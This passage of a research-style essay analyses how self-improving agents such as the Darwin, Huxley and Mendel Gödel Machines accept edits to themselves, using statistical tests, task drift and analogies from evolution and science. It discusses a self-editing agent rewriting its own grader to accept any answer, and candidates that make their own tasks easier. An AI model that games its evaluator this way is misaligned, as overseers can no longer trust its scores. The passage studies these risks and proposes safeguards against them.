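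Ordinary learners nearly always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often took the option they were meant to ignore, even though neither the loss nor the reward had changed. This outer loop selected learners by their results, which included the benefits of earlier shifts.

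An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop, so selection wasn't the only cause. An agent that has been cooperating is usually in the situation with higher rewards, so it can attribute those rewards to cooperating.

In a simulated news service, users were programmed to become more interested in a topic after being shown an article about it, and to come back less often if they disliked the top article. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, this extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. Because the users' reactions were programmed, the simulation can't show how large they are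 in real services, but it does show that selection can amplify them.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any shift a learner caused benefited another learner instead. This brought behaviour close to normal in the two small problems, except in some runs with few learners, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

A gate that compares a candidate's score after installation with the incumbent's earlier score favours candidates that make their own tasks easier. A paired test avoids this because both versions attempt the same tasks.

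### Where the never-falling guarantee fails

The theorem that utility never falls over a run assumes one fixed utility function. Let $s_0,\dots,s_K$ be the successive versions, and let $U_k(s)$ be the expected score of version $s$ on the tasks that arrive while $s_k$ is in use. The total change in the system's actual performance is

$$U_K(s_K)-U_0(s_0)=\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[U_k(s_{k+1})-U_k(s_k)\big]}_{\text{gains the gate tested}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[U_{k+1}(s_{k+1})-U_k(s_{k+1})\big]}_{\text{effect of changed tasks}} .$$

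If the task distribution is fixed, the effect of changed tasks is zero, so a series of real gains adds up to an overall gain. If the tasks change after each acceptance, this effect can be negative, and no test has measured it. The error budget still holds, since every accepted candidate may really have been better on the tasks in use at the time of its test.

Suppose a spam filter has two versions. Version A catches 95% of spam that contains links and 60% of spam hidden in images, while version B has these rates reversed. Spammers respond to whichever version is in use by sending 90% of their messages in the form it handles badly. While A is in use, it catches 63.5% of spam, and B would catch 91.5% of the same messages. The statistical test correctly accepts B, but the spammers then switch and B's rate falls to 63.5%. A would now catch 28 percentage points more spam than B. After ten updates,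 the test has correctly accepted ten gains of 28 points, but the filter still catches only 63.5% of spam once the spammers adapt.

If the mathematics agent improves and students start bringing it harder problems, its success rate may drop even though it would do better than the old version on every problem. The designer has to decide whether utility means the score on a fixed set of problems or on the problems students bring.

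### Deducting the drift

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai and colleagues prove that certified gains add up when the task distribution is fixed. For changing tasks, their Theorem 10 deducts the accumulated drift, measured in total variation distance, because one version's average score can change by at most that distance. If $\Delta_k$ is the gain certified at step $k$ and the certificates are correct, then

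$$U_K(s_K)-U_0(s_0)\ \ge\ \sum_k\Delta_k-\sum_k\mathrm{TV}(P_k,P_{k+1}),$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of tasks while $s_k$ is in use.

The deduction soon exceeds the gains. If ten updates each gain 2 points and each shifts the distribution by 3%, the formula guarantees only that performance has not fallen by more than 10 points. In the spam example, each update shifts the distribution by 80%, so even with a gain of 28 points, the formula guarantees only that performance has not fallen by more than 52.

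To use the deduction in deciding on a candidate, a designer also has to know it in advance. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when users respond to updates, the designer must bound the shift before deployment to apply their correction. Nobody has used the candidate yet, so the bound has to come from experience with similar updates or from assumptions about the users.

### Testing again after deployment

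The operator can instead install the candidate, wait for users to react, and run both versions on the new tasks. The operator has to replace some of the data after an update anyway. Cai and colleagues require fresh reference data after accepting a candidate because their main rule separates tasks that the incumbent fails from those it solves, and the accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent.

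The operator could leave a random half of users on the old version to find out how much of the shift is self-induced. But this split would miss reactions to the system as a whole. If spammers send the same messages to everyone, both halves receive the same spam. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), the theory of performative prediction leaves out the related case in which nobody deploys a model, so the effect of deployment can't be defined within it.

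Retesting the spam filter on new messages would only repeat the cycle, since the version not in use always looks better. Scoring each version on the spam it attracts would show that both catch 63.5%, and the switching would stop. But the same method would reward a news service for driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A paired test on shared tasks can't detect how spammers or readers react to a change, while comparing each version on its own tasks credits it for the reaction it causes. The operator may need both results, along with a judgement about which reactions are acceptable.

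### Making smaller changes

If the sensitivity is known, limiting the size of an update also limits the shift it can cause. In the city where retraining diverged, if the app moved only halfway from its old prediction to the latest average, its predictions would run 36, 41, 39.75 and 40.06, converging on 40. This works because the drivers' reaction moves the average in the opposite direction to the prediction. If the reaction moves the outcome in the same direction, as with the bank's interest rates, small steps may only slow the divergence. Suppose the default rate is 4% plus 1.2 times the predicted rate. The actual rate is then always higher than the prediction, so the predictions keep rising however small the steps are.

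Small steps don't remove the deduction for drift either. If an update half as large brings half the gain and half the shift, twice as many updates produce the same total gain and shift. Smaller gains also need more evidence to confirm. But smaller steps do give the operator a chance to notice a bad reaction before the system has moved far.

A prompt edit has no obvious size. Adding the word "not" changes three characters and may reverse what the agent does.

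### Certificates with a correction for shift

Sengupta, of JPMorgan Chase, combines several of these repairs in one design. The language model stays frozen, but the agent can adjust how often it uses each of a few short strategy instructions and can edit the prompts, tools and limits around the model. The design restricts how much those frequencies can change in each step, according to an estimated sensitivity.

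Edits to the prompts, tools and limits have to pass a gate that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the gate computes

$$L_k-\varepsilon\,W_1(R_{cand},R_{base}),$$

where $L_k$ is a lower confidence bound on the average gain, and $R_{cand}$ and $R_{base}$ are the distributions of the two versions' scores. The gate accepts the candidate if the result is above a small negative tolerance. If a separate test finds that the incumbent's scores have been drifting, the gate widens the confidence bound.

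The correction uses the distance between two sets of scores from the same tasks, both collected before deployment, so it doesn't measure a change in tasks or how users will react. On pass-or-fail tasks, this distance is the difference between the two pass rates. For any score, it is at least the difference in averages, so the corrected gain is at most $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the measured one. At a sensitivity of 1 or more, no candidate could show a positive gain, even one that left its users' behaviour unchanged. The tolerance also makes this a non-inferiority test against the latest version, so small losses can accumulate.

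Sengupta does not claim to have proved that the combination is safe. It remains open whether the limit on false acceptances still holds when the agent generates its own proposals and the edits change the tasks. The correction needs a known bound on the sensitivity, and the method behind the drift test was designed for external changes.

The experiments don't test the gate, because Sengupta left it out of the live runs to save time. Those runs used 52 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and four base models. The other mechanisms raised the number of problems solved by two strong models from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34, compared with a control in which the controllers did nothing. Each figure comes from a single run. Even if the full system solved everything the control solved, the exact test would give p-values of 0.06 and 0.03.

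### Changing the evaluator

An update to the evaluator alters the test directly. Suppose the program that marks the mathematics agent's answers rejects "1/2" when the answer key says "0.5". One possible edit fixes this, while another makes the program accept any number. Both raise the agent's score, so the score can't be used to tell which edit is correct.

In the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues put the evaluator and the rest of the testing machinery in a protected verification layer that candidates can't change. A certificate issued under the old rules doesn't authorise a change to this layer. The change needs its own argument for why later tests will be valid, and the record of past risk has to carry over. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* proposes testing on protected data for research agents that may eventually rewrite their evaluators.

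For a marking program, that argument could rest on human judgement. Suppose the old and new programs disagree on 30 of 1,000 answers, and people who don't know which program gave which mark agree with the new one on 26 of them. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00003. This is good evidence for the new program on answers of that kind, provided the agent didn't influence the people or the choice of answers.

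In Sengupta's design, the agent has a limited role in evaluation. It writes tests from a bug report, and the system keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code. These tests guide the search for a repair, while separate tests that the agent can't use measure the result. A bad test from the agent may misdirect the search, but it can't make a failed repair count as a success.

The Gödel machine has no protected layer of this kind. It may rewrite even its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so raises utility, although the Löbian obstacle can make this hard to prove. Its environment axioms can describe how the world responds to the machine's actions, so if they are true, the proof would account for the spammers' reaction. A test with the same scope would have to follow both versions through all their later decisions, using an evaluator that neither could change.

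## Present performance and the capacity for further improvement

When a system edits itself, each accepted candidate goes on to write the next one. The Gödel machine's proof accounts for this by comparing the whole future that would follow from each choice, including later rewrites, whereas a statistical test compares only the two versions' current scores.

Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of its tasks. One candidate replacement solves 55%, but its later edits to itself add only half a point each. Another solves 48% but has a better tool for changing code, and its later edits add 2 points each. After ten edits, the first candidate reaches 60% and the second 68%. A gate that compared only current scores would accept the first candidate and reject the second, even if it measured those scores perfectly.

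The mathematics agent avoids part of this problem because a separate model proposes its edits. Even so, an edit that lowers the agent's score could be a better starting point for the next edit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no single incumbent. It keeps an archive of versions and can build on any of them. Zhang and colleagues started it with one coding agent, a fixed language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. Each of its 80 rounds had five steps:

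1. The system drew a parent at random from the archive, with odds that favoured high scores and few children.
2. A second language model read the record of a task the parent had failed and suggested one new feature.
3. The parent wrote that feature into its own code, which created a child.
4. The evaluator ran the child on ten tasks and, if the child could still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two got another 140.
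5. The child joined the archive if it compiled and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

If version $i$ has score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

A version that scores 50% and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose it.

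The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The new features included editing single lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. On SWE-bench, the model that suggested features also received the hidden tests for the failed task, so these tasks were not a held-out set. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents and found no sign of memorised answers. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%, so at least some of the improvement was general.

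### Runs without the archive or without self-modification

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the design removed:

| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run without an archive made almost no progress, but it is weak evidence about a gate with one incumbent, because it replaced the incumbent with any child that could still edit code, however badly the child scored. Another run always edited the best version so far, which is closer to the greedy rule, and it finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench. None of the runs used a statistical gate.

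The 8-point gap between these two runs on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the table gives a single score for each alternative. On SWE-bench, the full system cost more than twice as much to run as either the version without an archive or the version without self-modification.

The run in which the first agent made every edit gives the most direct evidence that the later agents had become better at changing code. In that run, 32.5% of the SWE-bench children could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. With 80 independent attempts in each run, chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time.

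The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A greedy gate would have rejected both and lost all their descendants, including the best agent. But scores on 60 tasks have a standard error of about 6 points, so these two versions may have scored lower by chance and been no worse than their parents.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses a version's own score to decide how often to build on it. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang and colleagues argue that this score is a poor guide to what the version's descendants will achieve. They call a version together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and define the version's clade metaproductivity as

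$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal T,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\,U\Big(\underset{a'\in C(\mathcal T_B,a)}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\Big)\Big].$$

Here the system has a tree of versions $\mathcal T$, edits version $a$ next, and then follows its search policy $\pi$ until the budget runs out, producing a final tree $\mathcal T_B$. The clade of $a$ in that tree is $C(\mathcal T_B,a)$, and $U$ is the utility of the version that the policy would pick from the clade. The measure is therefore the expected utility of the version picked as best from the whole clade.

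Nobody can observe this value, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far. Suppose version A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 5 and 7 of 20. Version B solved 8 of 20 and its children solved 13 and 15. The pooled rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, so the system is more likely to edit B, even though A itself scored higher. To keep some variety, it draws a random number for each version from a distribution based on the pooled results and edits the version with the highest number.

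Testing a version is a separate decision from creating one. The system creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests it has about 55 versions, with an average of 15 tests each. It tests versions that do well more often, which pulls the clade's pooled rate towards that of its best members.

Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's measure predicted the highest pass rate among a version's descendants. They left out the branch containing that best descendant, so the pooled estimate couldn't simply include the answer. The correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction, were:

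| Method and predictor | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent: own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: pooled results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures support the claim that present scores are a weak guide to further improvement, but the size of the pooled estimate's advantage is uncertain. Each method's correlation comes from its own search tree, so the three methods were predicting different things. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44. The highest pass rate among many lightly tested descendants also depends partly on luck.

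Starting from the same agent and with 800 tests allowed, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the SWE-bench subset and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The difference in computing time was much clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

A gate can't use the pooled estimate when a candidate first appears, because the candidate has no descendants yet and the estimate is just its own score. To learn more, the system has to keep the candidate and let it produce children.

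### When the measure reproduces the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a machine that knew the true clade metaproductivity of every version could make the same decisions as the Gödel machine. The theorem applies to a simplified setting:

- Only the utility of the final version counts, with no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so a result doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened before it.
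- The machine knows the utility function, and finding proofs uses none of its budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit.

In this setting the Gödel machine holds one parent and one child, keeps one of them, and can never return to the other. The value of keeping a version is then the expected utility of whatever its line eventually produces, which is its clade metaproductivity. The machine accepts the child if

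$$\mathrm{CMP}(\text{child})>\mathrm{CMP}(\text{parent})$$

and keeps the parent otherwise.

The proof mostly shows that one definition matches another. It does not guarantee that the pooled estimate is accurate, because that estimate is based on past descendants and can mispredict future ones. The proof also assumes that tests are repeatable, which excludes systems whose updates change the tasks they receive. Finally, it assumes that proofs use no resources, whereas Schmidhuber's original utility function counts the resources they use.

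### Successors in 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same way of choosing parents but gives the agent more evidence for each edit. The agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or study how a version from another line attempted a task the agent failed, so versions that never led the archive can still supply useful information.

With 200 tests and 24 edits each, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised a Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. Without the comparisons between lines, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached only 74.6%. That is below the score of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither kind of comparison, so chance differences between runs may amount to several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for few repeat runs.

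The agents developed on Polyglot were also tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3% there, below the starting agent's 16.7%, even though it had gained 27 points on Polyglot. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 26.7%.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from the University of Cambridge, lets agents and their evaluators improve together. It chooses versions by their descendants' results, which a frozen evaluator scores (University of Cambridge, *who evaluates the evaluator*, 2026). Pooled results are hard to interpret if the evaluator changes between generations, because a stricter evaluator can make better descendants look worse. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed.

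### What an archive gives up

A strict gate with one incumbent can block a useful sequence of edits. Suppose reorganising an agent's code lowers its score by 2 points but allows a second edit that raises it by 6. The gate will almost always reject the first edit, so the system will rarely reach the net gain of 4 points. A proposer could put both edits into one candidate if it planned that far ahead. One agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced had learned to make several modifications in a single step, so a gate would have tested only their combined effect.

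An archive keeps the reorganised version alongside the old one. If the reorganisation turns out to be useless, the system has wasted some tests and later edits but still has the better version. It can therefore tolerate a rate of false acceptances that would gradually degrade a system that keeps only one version.

The tradeoff is that the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lacks the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee that, with high probability, every accepted change raises utility. A version only has to run and be able to edit code to enter the archive. The best agent in the archive may still carry harmful edits from its ancestors, hidden by larger gains. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or adversarial edit can persist in later descendants.

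The old versions are also safe only while the new ones can't affect anything outside the archive. All these coding agents ran in isolated environments.

### Choosing one version for use

Eventually an operator has to choose one version to use for real work. The top score in the archive tends to overstate that version's ability, because the best of many scores is partly luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's smaller gain on the full Polyglot set fits this pattern. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full set of 225. Since the full set includes the search tasks, the agent must have scored about 29% on the others.

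The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses more cautiously. It compares versions by a low percentile, apparently the first, of the range of utilities that fit their results. By this measure, a version that solved 45 of 60 tasks gets 60%, while one that solved 9 of 10 gets only 53%. This penalises versions with few tests, but it doesn't correct for choosing among dozens of versions.

The operator therefore needs a final paired test on fresh tasks, comparing the chosen version with the one in use. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check after a longer search that raised a SWE-bench Verified score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the chosen agent scored 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%, a difference of 11 tasks. If the two agents' results differed on a fifth of the tasks, the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

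Testing only the final version requires much less evidence than testing every edit before accepting it. To detect a 5-point gain with 80% power when two versions differ on a fifth of tasks, one test at the 5% level needs about 490 tasks. If that 5% were divided equally among tests of 80 edits, each test would need about 1,300 tasks. An operator who installs a new version every week still has to divide the 5% among the weekly tests.

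The final test shows only how well a version performs now. To show that a version is also better at improving itself, an evaluator would have to run the whole search several times from each version and compare the results. If final scores vary between runs by 2.3 points, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 17 full searches from each version.

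One system can also use an archive at one level and a strict gate at another. *The Darwin–Gödel Discovery Machine* describes an evolutionary search for drug-like molecules that keeps candidates if they satisfy chemical constraints. Changes to the search procedure would have to meet statistical limits on the risk of harm. The reported experiment improved the predicted binding of molecules derived from four starting compounds, but it tested only the search for molecules and left the gate on changes to the procedure for later work.

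## Biological evolution and empirical science as precedents

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its archive and the "Darwin" in its name from biological evolution, which has improved organisms for billions of years without proofs. Scientists have improved their theories in a similar way, by testing claims and keeping the ones that pass. Both processes have long histories that include many errors, so they offer some evidence about how a system performs when it accepts thousands of changes without proof.

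### Natural selection as a noisy gate

A mutation corresponds to a candidate self-improvement. It appears in one individual and counts as accepted when every member of the population carries it, which biologists call fixation. Fitness, roughly the number of offspring a carrier can expect compared with its rivals, corresponds to utility. Chance also affects which mutations are accepted, since the carrier of a useful mutation may die before breeding.

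Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a general formula for the chance that a mutation reaches fixation. In the simplest case, where a new mutation changes fitness by a small fraction $s$, it becomes

$$U=\frac{2s}{1-e^{-4Ns}}.$$

$N$ is the effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population where chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. A neutral mutation, with $s=0$, has a chance of $1/2N$. According to *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes*, estimates for humans and chimpanzees are typically between 10,000 and 30,000. With $N=10{,}000$, the results are:

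| Effect on fitness ($s$) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | 0.2% | 40 times |
| +0.0001 | 0.02% | 4 times |
| 0 | 0.005% | the same |
| −0.00001 | 0.004% | 81% |
| −0.0001 | 0.0004% | 7% |
| −0.001 | practically zero | about $2\times10^{-16}$ |

As a test for accepting improvements, natural selection has very little power. A mutation with a selective advantage of 0.001 disappears 99.8% of the time, though in a large population the same mutation will keep arising. A mutation with a disadvantage of 0.001 almost never spreads through the whole population, but selection barely affects one with a disadvantage of 0.00001.

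House mice have an effective population of about 450,000 to 810,000. Even at the lower figure, a mutation with a selective disadvantage of 0.00001 spreads through the population less than a millionth as often as a neutral one. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation* suggests that weak selection in small populations may explain why the regions that control human and chimpanzee genes show so little sign of selection against mutations.

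Natural selection in a population ten times as large can remove mutations a tenth as harmful, whereas a test with ten times as many tasks can detect gains only down to about a third as large. The two rules agree once time is included. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about $4N$ generations on average, where $N$ is the population size, so a population ten times as large produces a hundred times as many births during the comparison. A test with a hundred times as many tasks could likewise detect a gain about a tenth as large.

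A large population helps less if the advantage varies. If 1% of a very large population carries a gene with a constant advantage, the gene will almost certainly take over. Kimura showed that if the advantage changes at random between generations, and its average is a tenth of its variance, the gene's chance of taking over is only about 3%. An evaluator has a similar problem if a candidate's gain changes from month to month, because it can't measure that variation by adding more tasks from one month.

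### The drift barrier and Muller's ratchet

Genetic drift is chance change in how common a gene is. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued that drift stops selection from perfecting a trait, and his main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a gene that makes DNA copying more accurate gives its carriers an advantage. But each improvement leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the next one gives a smaller advantage. Eventually drift outweighs that advantage, and accuracy stops improving at a level known as the drift barrier.

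Mutation rates do fall roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size, across a thousandfold range of sizes, according to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* points out that it is less clear whether this also explains the differences among mammals. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* raises a stronger objection. It estimates the barrier for several species and finds that their mutation rates are well above it, by a factor of about 130 in fruit flies and more than 3,000 in baker's yeast.

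Cells also seem able to copy their DNA more accurately than they usually do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports experiments in which bacteria that lacked one repair system soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means. The paper still describes the drift barrier as the best explanation so far for the pattern across species. Kimura's formula implies that selection has some such limit, and the dispute is over whether mutation rates have reached it.

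A self-improving agent with a fixed number of test tasks reaches a similar limit once the remaining gains are smaller than the noise in the test.

Muller's ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller, affects populations that reproduce without mixing their genes. Offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes add new ones. If the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all die by chance, the population has no easy way to recreate them. In 1978 John Haigh calculated how many individuals belong to this best group. If each offspring gains $m$ new harmful mutations on average and each one lowers fitness by $h$, the number is about

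$$n_0=N e^{-m/h}.$$

With $N=10{,}000$, $m=0.1$ and $h=0.02$, the best group has about 67 members. Doubling the mutation rate reduces the expected number below one, so the population keeps losing its best group and average fitness falls.

Lin Chao demonstrated the effect in 1990 with a virus that infects bacteria. He took 20 lines through 40 rounds of growth and restarted each round from a single virus, which left very little variation for selection to act on. Average fitness fell by 22%.

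An agent with one incumbent resembles a population of one, because every undetected harmful edit passes to all later versions. But its developer can restore an old version, a remedy that Chao's viruses lacked.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Each lives in a flask of liquid with a little glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where it regrows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment, after several pauses and moves, restarted at 82,000 generations in September 2025.

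The researchers measure fitness with a kind of paired test. They mix an evolved population with a reference strain whose colonies have a different colour, let the two compete in the same flask, and count both before and after. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 such competitions on nine of the populations, about 40 for each population at each of three dates. All nine populations improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1%.

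The gains had become much smaller over time. A formula fitted to the first 50,000 generations,

$$w=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.095},$$

gives fitness relative to the ancestor after $t$ generations. It implies a gain of 46% in the first 10,000 generations and 3.9% between 40,000 and 60,000. A rival formula with an upper limit on fitness predicted only 1.3% for that later period, so the new measurements favoured continued improvement. They can't show that it will go on forever.

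In *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*, Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016) concluded from 264 genomes that, in populations that kept the original mutation rate, most of the genetic changes that spread were real improvements. Millions of cells survived each daily transfer, so drift was weak and selection could act on very small advantages.

Even so, these gains were measured in competition. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that a fitness gain of 70% doesn't mean the evolved bacteria grow 70% faster on their own. In separate flasks, they produce fewer cells than the ancestor, though the cells are larger. Kokko separates the gain against old competitors from the effect of living among new ones, much as a designer has to separate a tested gain from the effect of changed tasks. The gain from a mutation can also depend on how common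 the mutation is. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found this in the experiment for early mutations that researchers had considered beneficial under all conditions.

The bacteria also show that abilities the test never measures can get worse. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) measured how fast the evolved bacteria grew on other foods. After 20,000 generations, growth was faster than the ancestor's in 165 cases and slower in 99. After 50,000, it was faster in 119 and slower in 167.

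Most of the losses were in populations that had become hypermutators, with mutation rates about a hundred times the original. At 50,000 generations, the hypermutators had 39 gains and 115 losses, while the other populations still had more gains (80) than losses (52). Leiby and Marx attribute the decline mainly to mutations that did not affect growth on glucose and so accumulated unchecked. They chose foods on which earlier measurements had suggested losses, so the counts may overstate how much growth declined on foods in general.

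Yet in glucose, the three hypermutators that Lenski and colleagues tested were fitter than all six other populations, so a gate that measured only fitness in glucose would have ranked them first. Several populations also adapted to an incidental feature of their test. They came to depend on citrate, an ingredient of the liquid that they can't eat but that helps them obtain iron, according to *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*.

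### Why a flask can absorb mistakes

A lethal mutation in one of these flasks kills one cell among hundreds of millions. Each generation also changes little. In IFLScience's *The longest running evolution experiment has been going for 80000 generations*, Lenski puts the ancestor's rate at about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation, so about 1,999 of every 2,000 offspring have none. At a hundred times that rate, about 95% would still have none. Lenski says each population has had billions of mutations, but nearly every mutant competed with huge numbers of unchanged cells, and harmful mutations usually died out with their carriers.

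A system that replaces its only running version lacks these protections. A failure can affect everything the system does, one edit by a language model can rewrite a whole file, and a damaged version may keep running because no other version competes with it. An archive, smaller edits and isolated test runs provide some of these protections.

Separate lineages also reduce the risk of a dead end, since a single lineage could turn out to be the least successful or the most. One of the nine populations had both the lowest fitness and the smallest gain between 40,000 and 60,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues think that it may have reached a point from which few good mutations are available. Another population made the experiment's most striking advance when it began to use citrate as food after about 31,000 generations, which no other population has done, according to Michigan State University's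 *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

Some harmful mutations can become useful later. *From Bad to Good* simulated populations in which harmful mutations took over more often than simple theory predicts, partly because a second mutation turned the disadvantage into an advantage. An acceptance test that rejected every change that lowered performance would miss such pairs of changes.

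Evolution's success in nature is weaker evidence than it looks, because living species all descend from lineages that survived. Suppose 1,000 lineages each take 500 steps, and every step has a 1% chance of killing the lineage. About seven will survive, and a biologist who studied only those would find 500 steps without a disaster in each history and might conclude that the steps were safe.

Lenski's experiment avoids this bias because he chose the populations before they evolved. None of the 12 has died out, but at 95% confidence this is consistent with an extinction risk as high as 22% for each population. The populations have also had outside help, since Barrick reports that researchers had to restart some of them from earlier frozen samples after suspected contamination.

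### Severe tests and false findings

In science, the candidate is a claim, and someone who wants it to pass has usually designed the test. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, argues that a good result supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. For a claim that a true gain $\mu$ exceeds some value $\mu_1$, after an observed gain of $\bar x$, she measures severity as

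$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu>\mu_1)=\Pr(\bar X\le\bar x;\ \mu=\mu_1).$$

Suppose an edited prompt scores 4 points higher in a test, with a standard error of 2. The claim that the edit helps at all has a severity of 98%. Severity falls to 84% for the claim that the true gain exceeds 2 points, and to 50% for the claim that it exceeds 4. The same test can therefore be strong evidence of some gain but weak evidence of a useful one.

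Severity also depends on how the researcher found the result. If the researcher tried 20 edits and reported the best, a gain of at least 4 points would appear 37% of the time even if all 20 were worthless, so the severity of "some gain" drops from 98% to 63%. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated psychologists who could choose between two outcome measures, add more participants, control for sex and drop a condition. With all these choices, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 61%.

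Colin Howson and other Bayesian philosophers objected that severity does not account for the base rate, or how plausible a claim was before the test. Mayo replies that test results should show how well a claim has been probed, which differs from how probable the claim is.

The physician John Ioannidis used the base-rate calculation familiar from self-improvement gates in his 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, and added a term for bias. Let $R$ be the odds that a tested claim is true, $1-\beta$ the power, and $u$ the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive anyway. The probability that a positive finding is true is then

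$$\frac{(1-\beta)R+u\beta R}{R+\alpha-\beta R+u-u\alpha+u\beta R}.$$

A positive finding from a well-run clinical trial with even prior odds, 80% power and 10% bias has an 85% chance of being true. For an exploratory study with prior odds of 1 to 10, 20% power and 30% bias, the chance is 12%, compared with 29% without the bias.

These results depend heavily on the values chosen. Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland replied in 2007 that Ioannidis had assumed much of the bias that produces his conclusion, and had treated every significant result as if it had barely reached the 5% level. In 2014 Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated from the p-values in medical abstracts that 14% of reported findings were false. Critics answered that authors select which p-values to put in an abstract, so the estimate may be too low.

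### Repeating published experiments

Replication tests the scientific gate more directly. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had found a significant effect. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the repeats should also have reached significance, but only 35 did. The average effect in the repeats was about half the original size.

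Effects with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the 32 effects with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 reached significance again, compared with only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. If the same pattern held for self-improvements, it would be a reason for a self-improving system to use a stricter significance level than 5%.

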